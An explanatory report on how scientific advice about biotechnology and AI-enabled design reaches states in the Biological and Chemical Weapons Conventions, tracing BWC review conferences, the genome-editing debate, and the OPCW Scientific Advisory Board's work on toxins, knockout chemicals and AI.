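# How scientific experts warn treaty states about new technology risks: the case of biotechnology

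## How expert advice reaches the states in a treaty

Scientific experts advise the governments that have joined a treaty on what new research makes possible and what it means for the treaty's rules. In biotechnology, most of this advice concerns three treaties, two that ban weapons and one that protects biodiversity.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans developing, producing, acquiring and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, after 22 states had joined, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction. Global Issues' *Biological weapons ‘must not only be unthinkable but also impossible’* (2025) counted 188 states parties, the states that have accepted the treaty and must follow it. The BWC has no inspectors, and its only permanent staff work in the Implementation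 Support Unit, a small UN office in Geneva. States parties meet there every year for a Meeting of States Parties and roughly every five years for a Review Conference, which takes the major decisions. Article XII, reproduced in *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), requires the review to take account of new scientific and technological developments.

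The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 bans chemical weapons, including toxins used as weapons. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, therefore falls under both weapons treaties. States did create a body to verify the CWC's ban, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. It has inspectors, a director-general and a standing board of scientific advisers.

The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) commits its parties to conserve biodiversity, use it sustainably and share its benefits. The parties discuss synthetic biology because an engineered organism released into the wild could affect the species already there.

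### Who sits in the room

Most of the people who receive the advice are diplomats. UNODA's *Provisional list of participants* (2025) for the BWC meeting of December 2025 lists 118 states parties and omits about 70. Fourteen states sent only one delegate each, including San Marino, which sent an intern. Most of the people listed are ambassadors and embassy staff posted to Geneva, or officials from ministries of foreign affairs, defence and health.

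The list also includes scientists, spread unevenly across delegations. Kenya's thirteen delegates included two lecturers from Kenyatta University and a deputy director of a biotechnology research centre. South Korea brought four scientific staff from its disease control agency and a professor of pharmaceutical engineering. India's three delegates included one defence scientist. Russia listed 24 people, more than half of them experts from ministries and federal agencies.

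Minor (2016), in *Patterns in participation*, compared thirteen disarmament forums from 2010 to 2014 and found that lower-income countries attended less often, spoke less and sent smaller delegations. Ten years later, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) still described many BWC delegations as short of staff and resources.

A delegate who attends a meeting alone may struggle to judge a claim that a new way of making DNA would let a small laboratory produce a dangerous virus. She would have to know how often the method fails, how much hands-on skill it takes, and whether older methods had already made the virus just as easy to produce. Unlike a delegation that includes a virologist, she has no colleague beside her to ask. She can write to her capital, but it may have no office for the subject. *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological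 Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Science Council (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025), cites a 2021 index in which 183 of 195 countries lacked national oversight of the kinds of life-science research most open to misuse. The paper also reports that twelve states parties submitted working papers on science or science advice between the Review Conferences of 2016 and 2022, as did the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group made up mostly of developing countries.

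Delegations also lose experience because diplomats change posts every few years. Richard Guthrie, a long-time observer, writes in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports, that several organisations worked hard before the 2022 Review Conference to teach delegates how scientific advice operates. By February 2026, he could find perhaps a handful of those delegates still representing a country.

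### Synthetic biology, AI-enabled design and dual use

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms, or the redesign of existing ones. Its practitioners write a DNA sequence on a computer, make or order the DNA, and put it into a cell, which then follows the new instructions. The standard peaceful example is the malaria drug artemisinin, which comes from sweet wormwood, a plant with unreliable harvests. Researchers in California moved genes from the plant into baker's yeast. Grown in a fermentation tank, the yeast makes artemisinic acid, which chemists convert into the drug.

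AI-enabled design is the use of AI models to propose new molecules, proteins or genomes with chosen properties. A model trained on known proteins learns which chains of amino acids fold into which shapes. The researcher chooses a target, the model proposes chains that should bind to it, and a laboratory makes and tests the most promising ones. In 2025 David Baker's group at the University of Washington and its collaborators reported proteins designed this way that bind toxins from snake venom. The proteins protected mice from lethal doses of the toxins.

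Both technologies are dual use, meaning the same knowledge, material or equipment can serve peaceful or hostile purposes. Yeast that makes a plant's medicine is evidence that yeast can make other plant compounds, some of which are poisons. A model that fits a protein to a target works the same way whatever the user wants the protein for. Officials therefore learn little about anyone's intentions from the yeast or the software alone.

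According to NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025), gene editing, gene drives (which push a gene through a wild population), and DNA sequencing and synthesis, together with AI, have significantly increased dual-use risk. The report adds that cheaper, more accessible laboratory equipment has made such work more feasible for non-state groups. More people also work in biotechnology, and in more countries. Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021), in *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), counted 31 countries whose researchers published on biotechnology in 1990 and 113 in 2018. The number of authors rose from 664 to 14,652 over the same period. Nearly all of this is good for medicine and farming, but it also means that no government can learn from its own laboratories alone what is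 happening in the field.

### What the ban already covers

The BWC bans biological agents by purpose rather than by a list of forbidden germs, which would have become outdated. Article I, as reproduced by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), says states must never acquire biological agents or toxins of a type or in a quantity that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Under this rule, which lawyers and diplomats call the general purpose criterion, any agent or material is banned unless its holder has a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose.

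A clinic, for example, may keep botulinum toxin, which is extremely poisonous, because tiny doses relax muscle spasms. But a government would be breaking the treaty if it held a thousand times as much of the toxin as its patients could use and had no other peaceful reason for the stock.

OPBW's *Lecture No 8*, a set of teaching slides on the treaty, quotes a Review Conference declaration that the BWC "unequivocally applies to all natural or artificially created" agents and toxins. The treaty therefore already bans weapons made from organisms that nobody has built yet.

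BWC states can act on a biologist's warning about a new kind of agent without adding a ban or amending the treaty, but they may need help with the measures that support the existing ban. Revill and colleagues point out that new science can change how useful biological weapons look to a government, weaken export controls, and improve the detection of outbreaks, all without changing the treaty's scope. For example, a licensing officer can stop a shipment of a dangerous virus, but this is less effective once a laboratory elsewhere can build the virus from ordered DNA. Advice about such problems helps with implementation, the laws and checks in each country. Other advice bears on verification, such as what traces a hidden weapons programme would leave, or on preparedness for an attack. Some advice only gives delegations a shared understanding of what a technology can do.

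States disagree about which of these uses matter most. UNIDIR sent a questionnaire to all 183 states then party to the BWC, and 42 replied. Of the 41 that rated possible subjects for a scientific review, all rated the risks of new technology important or essential, 38 said the same of compliance, and 35 of national implementation. They were divided on international cooperation, which in BWC language means access to technology for peaceful uses. It was rated important or essential by 16 of 17 respondents from the Non-Aligned Movement, compared with 7 of 16 from the Western Group. The sample is small and self-selected, but the split fits decades of BWC argument, in which some states mainly want warnings and others also want a share of the benefits.

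Scientists can apply the criterion only in part, because it depends on purpose, which a laboratory cannot measure. Forman and colleagues note that an outbreak that begins with a changing climate or a laboratory accident is not a biological attack, and that the response to it lies outside the BWC. Experts can say what an agent is and how hard it would be to make, but intelligence services and ultimately governments have to judge whether someone holds it as a weapon.

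The CWC also has a general purpose criterion. In addition, it has schedules, which are lists of chemicals that determine what states must declare and what inspectors check. These lists can fall behind the science even when the ban does not. The CBD bans no class of organism, so its parties use expert advice to decide whether a technology needs rules.

### From discovery to decision

A warning has to pass through four steps. First, someone has to notice a risk, who may be a researcher whose own experiment gave an unsettling result or a group doing horizon scanning, the structured search for early signs of developments that may matter later. Roussos (2023), in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, lists raising the alarm, framing problems and assessing options among the jobs that scientists do for policymakers outside research itself.

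Experts then assess what the first person saw. Many alarming results turn out to be old methods under a new name, or to work only in the laboratory that published them. Forman and colleagues suggest that advisers score each topic from 1 to 5 on criteria such as relevance to the treaty, technical maturity, urgency and potential for weaponisation. To judge novelty, advisers would consider whether a technology is truly new or a new way of doing what people can already do. This is a sensible filter, but a cheaper and easier way of doing an old thing can still be a serious danger. A panel that scored such a technology low on novelty would have to flag the danger under another criterion.

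Third, a report has to reach the states in a form they can use. At an event UNIDIR (2026) held in Geneva in August, people with experience of the UN Secretary-General's science board said that advice has an impact only after someone has adapted it for diplomats in short papers and informal briefings. The OPCW's director-general also adapts advice for the states, responding to every report from the scientific board with an official document that picks out the findings relevant to matters they are already considering.

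Finally, the states decide how to respond. They can note the report and take no further action. A state can also change its own practice without the others' consent. The United Kingdom, for example, revised how it applies the CWC after the OPCW's board answered a question in 2016 about the molecular structure of certain chemicals. States can also make a decision together.

The consensus rule, under which a decision passes only if no state objects, can block joint decisions. In the BWC, it gives every member a veto, even over the agenda. The 2023 Meeting of States Parties could not adopt its rules of procedure after Russia objected to how they treated observers, and CBW Events reported that the meeting held no substantive discussion. The 2022 Review Conference agreed on a final document, but left out the usual article-by-article review because delegations could not agree on how to mention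 recent allegations of weapons research, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, a brief from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The CWC allows a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, yet its 2023 Review Conference also ended without an agreed final document. The CBD's parties never agreed on a voting rule for substantive matters, so they work by consensus too.

Delegates who defend the consensus rule say that multilateral action depends on it. They have a point, since the BWC leaves each state to carry out what it has agreed, and a government that lost a vote might not carry out the decision. But under this rule, a scientific report can be correct, timely and well written and still lead to no joint decision because one delegation dislikes something else in the package.

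### The channels

Five kinds of channel carry advice along this route. One is a standing advisory board, a fixed group of experts with a lasting mandate. The OPCW's board has 25 members, who serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. The director-general puts questions to the board and passes its replies to the states. Such a group is small enough to function and lasts long enough to learn what diplomats need. But 25 people cannot cover all of chemistry, let alone biology, and members may be less independent in practice than they are on paper. Revill and colleagues cite research by Katie Smallwood, who found that some members of the OPCW board kept very close ties with their national delegations.

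At an open meeting of experts, by contrast, every state party may send whomever it likes. BWC states held such meetings for years, each to inform the Meeting of States Parties that followed. This format lets more countries and disciplines contribute, but a state may send a diplomat to make a political point, and nobody is responsible for drawing a conclusion. In 2008 the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, observed that the yearly meetings were supposed to turn the experts' material into "common understandings", but that the status of these was unclear because no mandate specified whether the meetings could take decisions.

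An advisory body can appoint a temporary group of specialists to report on a single subject and then disband. The OPCW calls such a group a temporary working group, and the CBD calls it an Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group. When a standing board lacks the necessary expertise, appointing one of these groups is the usual solution.

In the other two channels, which start outside any treaty, scientists organise an independent conference or publish a warning in a journal. They choose the question, invite whom they want and need no government's permission, so they can begin as soon as they are worried. But no official has a duty to pass on their findings and no delegation has to respond, so a sympathetic government, a UN office or one of the non-governmental organisations that attend as observers must bring the warning to the treaty's meetings.

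### The linear picture and what happens in practice

In the BWC talks, the process by which expert advice reaches states is "rather messy", according to CBW Events. People who have never worked with scientific advisers tend to imagine that officials ask a question, experts answer it, and officials act on the answer. Scholars call this the linear model, and *Examining Climate Policy-Making Through a Critical Model of Evidence Use* describes its central assumption as the belief that impartial expertise can inform decision-makers directly and decisively. CBW Events noted the same belief in delegates' speeches at the BWC talks.

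Much of the confusion comes from what states ask their advisers. Suppose they ask whether yeast engineered to produce a plant toxin amounts to a new biological weapon. The advisers would have to say no, since the toxin is an old one and the general purpose criterion covers it, and a delegate who heard only that answer would be reassured. But if the states asked whether export controls on the plant still keep the toxin from people who would misuse it, the same advisers might well say that they no longer do.

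Experts often know which question would have been more useful, but a strictly linear procedure gives them no chance to say so. Some of the questions they receive are not scientific. In 2001, one observer recalled that the OPCW's board had at one point served as a "dumping ground" for awkward issues that only looked technical. Other institutions have found ways to avoid these problems. The European Union's science advisers, for example, first write a scoping paper so that officials and scientists can agree on what the scientists can reasonably answer. Forman and colleagues want something similar for the BWC. The scientists who chair an advisory body could send a request back, and states would explain in each request why they need the advice and how they plan to use it.

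The linear model has one advantage, which is that it keeps advisers at a distance from politics. When advisers help to write the questions, a delegation that dislikes the answer can accuse them of having chosen it. In *Making Science Relevant*, Sundqvist and Linke (2024) compared the bodies that advise governments on climate change and on the seas. They concluded that anyone assessing such a body has to look at both the links between science and policy and how far the two have merged. At the OPCW, the director-general does much of the work of linking them, by framing questions for the board and explaining its answers to the states. The BWC has nobody in that position, and its members are still negotiating over a permanent advisory mechanism.

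## The Biological Weapons Convention's review conferences and meetings of experts

Article XII of the BWC, as reproduced by UNODA, required states to hold a conference five years after the treaty took effect and to consider "any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention". The article does not specify who should identify these developments, who should judge their importance, or what should follow. It also did not provide for a second conference, so states have had to arrange each one at the conference before it. They recommended a five-year interval for twenty years before deciding in 2011 to make it a rule.

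The early review conferences settled whether the ban still covered new scientific developments. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Background information document submitted by the Implementation Support Unit* (2018), an official history of the treaty's meetings, the 1986 conference concluded that the treaty covers all relevant scientific developments, current and future. Because of the general purpose criterion, delegates could have reached that conclusion without scientific advice, and no later discovery was likely to change it. It was harder to judge whether export controls, disease surveillance and laboratory rules still worked, and a Review Conference had two or three weeks to cover the whole treaty.

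Delegates to the review conferences received background papers. In 1980 states agreed that the UN should circulate whatever governments reported about relevant science. By 2011 the BWC Implementation Support Unit was preparing a paper on science for the Review Conference and annexing states' contributions. In an addendum to the unit's *New scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention* (2011), China warned that hostile use of new biotechnology was growing. Before the 2022 conference, according to SIPRI, the background papers covered eight subjects, from finances to compliance, and states did not ask for one on science until a preparatory meeting that April. They told the unit to compile it from information they submitted. Such a paper contains what governments chose to send. If two of them disagree about how dangerous a technique is, the unit can print both views but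 has no mandate to decide which is right.

States got more from experts when they asked them precise questions. In 1987 a group of scientific and technical experts met for about two weeks and settled what governments should declare each year about their laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. In 1991 the Third Review Conference asked another group, known as VEREX, which measures could show whether a state was complying with the treaty. VEREX met four times in Geneva in 1992 and 1993. It examined 21 measures, from satellite surveillance to taking samples inside a laboratory, and agreed that some would strengthen the treaty.

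States had also decided in advance that a simple majority could call a conference to consider the VEREX report, so no single state could veto one. A majority did call one, and in September 1994, a year after the group's last session, the conference opened negotiations on measures that could go into a legally binding agreement. The negotiations failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, and states have argued ever since about whether to resume them.

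### Yearly meetings without the power to decide

The Fifth Review Conference adjourned in December 2001 without a final report. When it resumed a year later, states agreed to hold annual meetings, a much smaller step than adopting a new treaty text. From 2003, a Meeting of Experts would prepare each year for a Meeting of States Parties, and together they would "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action" on a few listed topics. This format changed three times.

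| Years | Length of the yearly expert meetings | Place of new science on the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | Two weeks | No item of its own; codes of conduct for scientists in 2005 |
| 2007–2010 | One week | One topic in 2008, on preventing misuse of advances in biology |
| 2012–2015 | One week | A standing item every year |
| 2018–2020 | Eight days, divided among five meetings | A two-day meeting on science, known as MX2 |

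Science gained a permanent place on the agenda while the time for expert meetings shrank. The standing item began in 2012 with the machines and software that let researchers read, write and analyse DNA quickly. Hart and Trapp, in *Science, Technology, and the Biological Weapons Convention*, called it the first systematic look at science by BWC states since VEREX. They expected participants to have trouble moving from listing advances to judging what they meant for the treaty. They also pointed out that states could not take collective decisions at these meetings, so any joint response to what the experts said in 2012 would have to wait until the 2016 Review Conference.

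An expert's conclusion had to pass through three meetings before it became a decision, and each meeting acted by consensus. The Meeting of Experts adopted a factual report. The Meeting of States Parties considered that report in December and could draw conclusions from it. The next Review Conference then considered the results and decided what to do. One state could block a conclusion at any of these stages, and nobody had to act on a conclusion that did not pass all three.

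The Implementation Support Unit, which states created in 2006 with three full-time staff, organised the meetings, collected the yearly declarations and encouraged more countries to join. Later it also ran a database that matched offers of help with requests, and a programme that paid for delegates from developing countries. Despite these duties, the staff also worked on science, producing papers such as *Advances in enabling technologies* (2012), a background paper for that year's experts. Most states would have accepted a larger unit. But Spain vetoed an expansion that the rest of the European Union supported in the last two hours of the 2011 Review Conference, according to The Trench's *BTWC 8th RevCon Final Document*, a blog post by a veteran of four such conferences. In 2022 states gave the unit one more post, for five years only. They did not specify its tasks, although the BioWeapons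 Prevention Project, a network of non-governmental groups that follows the treaty, understood that these would include science.

The BWC Meeting of Experts' *Report of the Meeting of Experts* (2015) describes an ordinary year. A hundred states parties met in Geneva for five days in August and discussed four subjects, including science, in two sessions each. They heard 80 statements or presentations from states, seven from international organisations and eight from invited guests, or about twelve per session. A UN session normally lasts three hours, which left about fifteen minutes for each contribution and any discussion of it.

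The chairman, a Malaysian ambassador, then collected the main points in a table of extracts, each labelled with the delegation and date. On science, the United States had argued that written instructions might not be enough to make a biological weapon, because much of the skill comes only from practice. India did not want vaccine work "unnecessarily highlighted as posing risk". Russia wanted criteria for deciding which research was relevant to the treaty. The table is a useful record of what governments thought, but the meeting noted that the chairman's paper "had not been agreed and had no status".

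### Genome editing, from 2014 to the 2016 conference

Genome editing, or changing an organism's DNA at a chosen place, was one of the technologies in that table. The best-known method, CRISPR, comes from a defence system in bacteria. A short guide molecule leads an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, which the enzyme cuts. When the cell repairs the cut, it may disable a gene or take in a new sequence. Biochemists described the tool in 2012. Two years later, speakers at the BWC's August expert meeting raised CRISPR and gene drives among other advances, according to *The third day* (2014), one of Guthrie's daily reports for the BioWeapons Prevention Project.

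Switzerland went further in 2015, with a presentation that called CRISPR a tool of great benefit and significant risk. It warned that investigators might no longer be able to tell whether an organism had been engineered or had mutated naturally, and that the effects of a gene drive might be irreversible. That December, Guthrie wrote for the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2015) that the new editing tools seemed likely to change the context in which the treaty operates. The warning had therefore reached the states well before their Review Conference of November 2016, the first meeting at which they could act on it.

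Governments also brought proposals to that conference for handling such warnings better. The Implementation Support Unit's list of papers includes nine on how the BWC should review science. Russia proposed a scientific advisory committee. Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States, Spain and three Nordic countries wrote about improving the review process, and Iran and the Non-Aligned Movement also submitted papers. NTI's *November BWC Review Conference Tackles Major Biosecurity Developments like Gene Drives* reported that two analysts, Gabrielle Tarini and Raymond Zilinskas, had called for an advisory body, using gene drives as their main example.

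The conference agreed to none of it. Delegates could not settle on a work programme for the following years, so the expert meetings stopped. They kept a yearly Meeting of States Parties and asked the first one, in 2017, to try again to agree on a programme. The blog The Trench reported that many countries blamed Iran in their closing speeches, without naming it. In its account, Iran wanted to return to negotiations on a binding agreement, like those that ended in 2001, and used the consensus rule to block anything less. Many non-aligned states also wanted a binding agreement, but they were angry at losing the practical cooperation on offer that day.

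In December 2017 the states agreed on a new programme after the treaty's three depositary governments, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, submitted a joint proposal. The next expert meeting took place in August 2018, three years after the last. The failure in 2016 caused only part of that gap, since the old programme had been due to end in 2015 anyway, but because of it the states lost a year of expert meetings and a chance to improve them.

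Meanwhile, scientists outside the treaty were studying genome editing. Biosecure's *Genome editing and biosecurity* (2017), a background paper for a meeting of scientific bodies, lists 13 reports on the subject from 2015 to 2017, nearly all by national or regional science academies. The reports differed on the danger. Europe's academies, for instance, questioned whether genome editing created new concerns about deliberate misuse, because it mostly simplified what microbiologists could already do to microbes. They also thought it might make natural and deliberate epidemics harder to tell apart, a concern similar to the Swiss warning of 2015.

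### Two days in August 2018

Mackby (2018) reported in *Experts Debate Biological Weapons Challenges* that the new programme gave genome editing its first separate item on a BWC agenda. The item was discussed at MX2, which met on 9 and 10 August. Pedro Luiz Dalcero, a Brazilian diplomat, chaired the meeting, and his late appointment left less time to prepare.

The first speakers were mostly scientists. The American delegation asked Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security to present the United States' *Recent Advances in Gene Editing and Synthesis Technologies and their Implications* (2018). She was one of the experts who had done the work behind it. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, spoke as a guest about a study of synthetic biology he had led for the US National Academies. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *MX2* (2018), he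 told delegates to judge a new capability by how easy the technology is to use, how well it would work as a weapon, what skills and resources an attacker would need, and how far defenders could limit the harm. The 2015 table of extracts had lacked this kind of method.

Switzerland, Australia, the United Kingdom and Iran presented working papers on genome editing the next day, and six other delegations spoke. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *MX2 wraps up scientific developments, look to MX3 on national implementation* (2018) summarised the discussion. Speakers said that editing poses a limited risk by itself, because changing a microbe's genes is only one of many steps towards a weapon. They also said that editing could help researchers develop treatments, and that governments should regulate how people use a technique, not only the technique itself. The Netherlands, supported by France,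 expected that an attacker in the next five years would be more likely to use a natural organism than an engineered one. Iran and others responded to the discussion of regulation by citing Article X, the treaty's promise of access to biology for peaceful purposes.

This was a better discussion than the old format usually allowed, but only ten delegations took part, at a time when the treaty had 181 members. Mackby thought few delegations had the technical expertise to write papers and give presentations. The meeting also ran out of time to draw conclusions. Delegates received a draft report just before lunch on the second day and adopted it mid-afternoon, so it covered little more than procedure.

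Dalcero therefore wrote up the substance himself for the Meeting of States Parties in December. Lentzos reports in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation* that Dalcero advised concentrating on the subjects where delegations were closest to agreement. He thought two of these, ways of assessing risk and a voluntary code of conduct for scientists, offered the best prospect of an agreed result at the next Review Conference. Genome editing, the year's special subject, was not one of them. The December meeting had been cut from four days to three for lack of money, partly because some states paid late or not at all. After long negotiations it adopted a single line on the expert meetings, recording that "no consensus was reached on the deliberations including any possible outcomes". Guthrie, who watched the late-night session, attributed this to Iran and noted that China and Russia,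 often its allies, were visibly frustrated.

MX2 met twice more. In 2019 American and British papers discussed risk assessment, as Dalcero had suggested, and the meeting adopted another procedural report. The pandemic delayed the 2020 session by a year. When the Review Conference met in late 2022, it could say only that it "regrets that no consensus was reached" on what the experts had discussed. The decisions and recommendations in the BWC Ninth Review Conference's *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) do not mention genome editing. States had also dropped the usual article-by-article review, where they might have recorded a common view of genome editing. They left the scientific review to a mechanism that a new Working Group would design. In the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), Guthrie wrote that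 perhaps the most significant omission was the lack of any detail on that review and on a parallel process for peaceful cooperation.

More than eight years after speakers first raised CRISPR in Geneva, BWC states had reached no joint conclusion about it. Weapons made with it were illegal throughout, and if the Dutch and French were right about the next five years, the delay may have done little harm in this case. But the states had not agreed on practical matters, such as how investigators of an outbreak should look for signs of editing. A technology that went from discovery to misuse faster than genome editing would have left them no time to agree.

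### The dispute over the open format

Critics faulted the reviews of science while the meetings were still going on. In a working paper for a 2015 meeting, Switzerland argued that the existing reviews, even when done in good faith, might lack the breadth, depth and expertise to give reliable results. The OPCW told the same meeting that the life sciences would outpace the review cycles of both the biological and chemical weapons treaties and needed constant monitoring. The BioWeapons Prevention Project describes a long-standing view among many BWC states that a brief look at science every five years is inadequate. Critics also argued that spotting a development is not enough, and the Project adds that experts and policymakers need an effective process to bring them together.

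Lentzos puts most of the blame on consensus. She argues that states usually reach it by finding wording that hides their differences, often by reusing sentences from earlier documents, and that this takes up time they could spend on science. The final documents support her argument. In 2006 the Review Conference declared that the yearly Meetings of States Parties had "engendered greater common understanding" of how to strengthen the treaty. The 2022 conference used the same phrase in the paragraph where it regretted that states had agreed nothing about the expert meetings.

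The small secretariat and short sessions also mattered, but they do not explain what happened in December 2018. By then the states had heard from scientists for two days, and a chairman had picked out the two subjects on which they were closest to agreement. A unit of thirty people could have written him a better paper, but the same delegation could still have blocked it. The OPCW's scientific board, by contrast, does not need any state's approval for its findings.

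Some governments want the review to stay open because they worry that a few experts, mostly from countries with large biotechnology industries, could declare a technique dangerous, and that exporting countries could then stop selling the equipment. Pakistan said in 2014 that states parties should drive the review of science, and in 2015 that the dual-use nature of a technology should not become a pretext for keeping it from developing countries. Iran objected to using new science as a reason to restrict trade. An open meeting lets the countries that would lose access respond to the experts immediately. If the meeting reaches a result, it is also harder to dismiss as other countries' science.

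The open meetings brought in outsiders whom a closed committee might never have heard. The guests in 2015 included the Uganda Virus Research Institute and a network of vaccine manufacturers from developing countries. National science academies became regular contributors, mostly through their global network, the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP). In September 2015, before the Eighth Review Conference, 72 delegates from 30 countries attended the academies' meeting in Warsaw to discuss scientific trends relevant to the treaty, according to a Royal Society booklet. The academies published their findings as a technical report, a shorter version for non-specialists and an executive summary. UNODA lists all three among the materials from an event during that December's Meeting of States Parties. In April 2016 the academies met again to consider why the treaty needed a scientific advisory process.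 At another event, in December 2017, academies from Jordan, Pakistan, South Africa and Switzerland described their work with scientists on biosecurity, according to IAP (2018).

Experts gave most of this advice at side events, usually over breakfast or lunch, which delegates were free to skip. Diplomats who attended could learn a good deal, but what they learned entered the official report only if a delegation repeated it in the main session, and the academies could not know whether any would. Defenders of the format reply that better-informed delegates are worth having even without an agreed text, which is plausible but very hard to check.

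Their best evidence is the code of conduct for scientists. The experts discussed it in 2005 and 2008. At MX2 in 2018, China and Pakistan presented a model code that many countries supported, a guest from Tianjin University explained what such codes should contain, and German and French delegates described their own countries' experience. This work led in 2021 to the Tianjin Guidelines, a set of principles for research institutions and governments that want to write their own codes. Endorsing the guidelines had broad support at the 2022 Review Conference, but the negotiators removed the endorsement to try to reach consensus. Because the guidelines are voluntary, universities and academies can use them anyway.

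## The chemical weapons treaty's Scientific Advisory Board and its report on AI

The Chemical Weapons Convention, drafted about twenty years after the BWC, provides for scientific advice. Under Article VIII, the states parties direct the OPCW's director-general to set up a Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts. The board has existed since 1998. Governments nominate candidates, and the director-general chooses among them. Members serve at most two consecutive three-year terms.

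The board reports to the director-general, who sends a written reply to the Executive Council, the 41 states that govern the OPCW between its yearly conferences. The OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Seventeenth Session* (2012), for example, went to the council eleven weeks after the board met in November 2011. The OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirtieth Session* (2021) took thirteen weeks, and its *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024) took five. No state has to approve the reply before the council receives it, but the council may take no action on it.

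This arrangement gives the director-general a good deal of influence, since he also tells the board what he wants to know. According to the OPCW (2025), Director-General Fernando Arias began his address to the April 2025 session by discussing AI, then encouraged members to keep a broad perspective. A director-general with little interest in science could fail to ask important questions, but he would find it harder to hide an unwelcome finding because the board's reports are public.

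Article VIII also lets the director-general create temporary working groups. These usually combine a few board members with outside specialists, work for a year or two, and hand a report to the board. The board then decides whether to adopt the report, and the director-general decides whether to endorse it.

In its early years the board dealt mostly with narrow technical matters, such as how dilute a listed chemical must be before a factory no longer has to declare it. *The Scientific Advisory Board* (2024), a short history, describes how the board moved to broader subjects after the treaty's first decade. Temporary groups studied education, verification, investigations, the convergence of chemistry and biology, and biotoxins, which are poisons that living things make.

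### Where the two weapons treaties overlap

Chemists can now build small proteins that once came only from living cells, and companies use engineered microbes to make chemicals that once came from oil. From 2011 to 2014, the board's working group on the convergence of chemistry and biology studied what these changes meant for the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit chemical plants.

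One difficulty was that the treaty does not specify whether fermentation counts as synthesis. States must declare any plant that has "produced by synthesis" more than 200 tonnes a year of certain organic chemicals that are not on the treaty's schedules. The diplomats who wrote this had in mind a factory with reactors and pipes, but yeast in a fermentation tank can make some of the same chemicals. The board advised that fermentation should count, because a chemical has the same properties however it is made.

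Governments had practical reasons to hesitate. A broad reading could bring in breweries and fuel-alcohol plants, which make large amounts of ethanol, an organic chemical that raises no weapons concern, and inspectors can visit only a limited number of sites. The states had not adopted a common reading by the 2018 Review Conference, which ended without an agreed final document. The question affects a large part of the OPCW's work. Its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industry inspections in 2025, 130 of them at plants in this general category. The board could settle the scientific part of the question, but it had no authority to decide who should accept more inspections.

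Another temporary group, on the analysis of biotoxins, worked in 2021 and 2022. Two treaties ban toxin weapons, but only the CWC has an organisation with laboratories to test for toxins. Testing for toxins is harder than testing for nerve agents, which are small molecules that a laboratory can usually identify by vaporising the sample and weighing the fragments. Ricin is a large protein that would break down if vaporised, so analysts cut it into known pieces or catch it with antibodies. Saxitoxin, a poison from algae that collects in shellfish, is small but needs another method. Analysts also have to show that the toxin in a sample was still active.

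The overlap became a practical matter in February 2026, when Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden said that epibatidine had killed Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition politician who died in prison in 2024. They had found it in samples from his remains. Epibatidine comes from a South and Central American frog, and chemists have made it since the 1990s while searching, unsuccessfully, for new painkillers. It is not listed in the CWC's schedules.

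Arias replied to the five governments on 2 March. He wrote that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity falls under the CWC, whether the chemical came from an animal or a laboratory. He told the council that this did not prevent BWC states from taking up the case as well. The letter did not settle who had poisoned Navalny, and Russia sent the OPCW several notes of its own. But the governments received a clear answer on the law about a natural toxin within about two weeks, whereas the BWC has no official whose job includes giving one.

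### A vote on knockout chemicals

Some of the board's advice has led to a joint decision by member states. The best example concerns chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as the strong opioids that anaesthetists use. The CWC allows the use of toxic chemicals, such as tear gas, for law enforcement. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages. The siege ended, but more than 120 hostages died, most of them from the drugs. Several governments worried that states could develop such aerosols for the police and later give them to the army.

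The board had studied the pharmacology of these chemicals, and in its report for the 2013 Review Conference it advised against calling them "non-lethal". Nobody can control how much of an aerosol each person in a room breathes in, and a dose that puts one adult to sleep may stop another from breathing. By 2018 the board regarded the science as settled and left the remaining questions to governments.

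Australia, Switzerland, the United States and other states turned this advice into a proposal. On 1 December 2021 the yearly conference of CWC states adopted it by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. The decision records an understanding that spraying such chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement under the treaty. It does not cover other ways of giving them.

This channel was slow. The decision came nineteen years after the siege and about nine years after the board's report. The advice also needed governments willing to campaign for it. Holding a vote allowed the decision to pass despite ten opponents, but Russia, one of the ten, may feel free to ignore an understanding it never accepted.

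### How the board came to study AI

The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of the temporary working group on the subject, traces the board's interest in AI to 2012, when the board remarked on the growth of databases of biologically active chemicals. Participants at a 2017 workshop in Brazil discussed uses of AI. The next year, the board included a section on AI and large datasets in its report to the Review Conference and recommended that the OPCW keep assessing them. The board held a two-day workshop on AI in June 2022, and in February 2023 it recommended close monitoring of AI-assisted chemistry.

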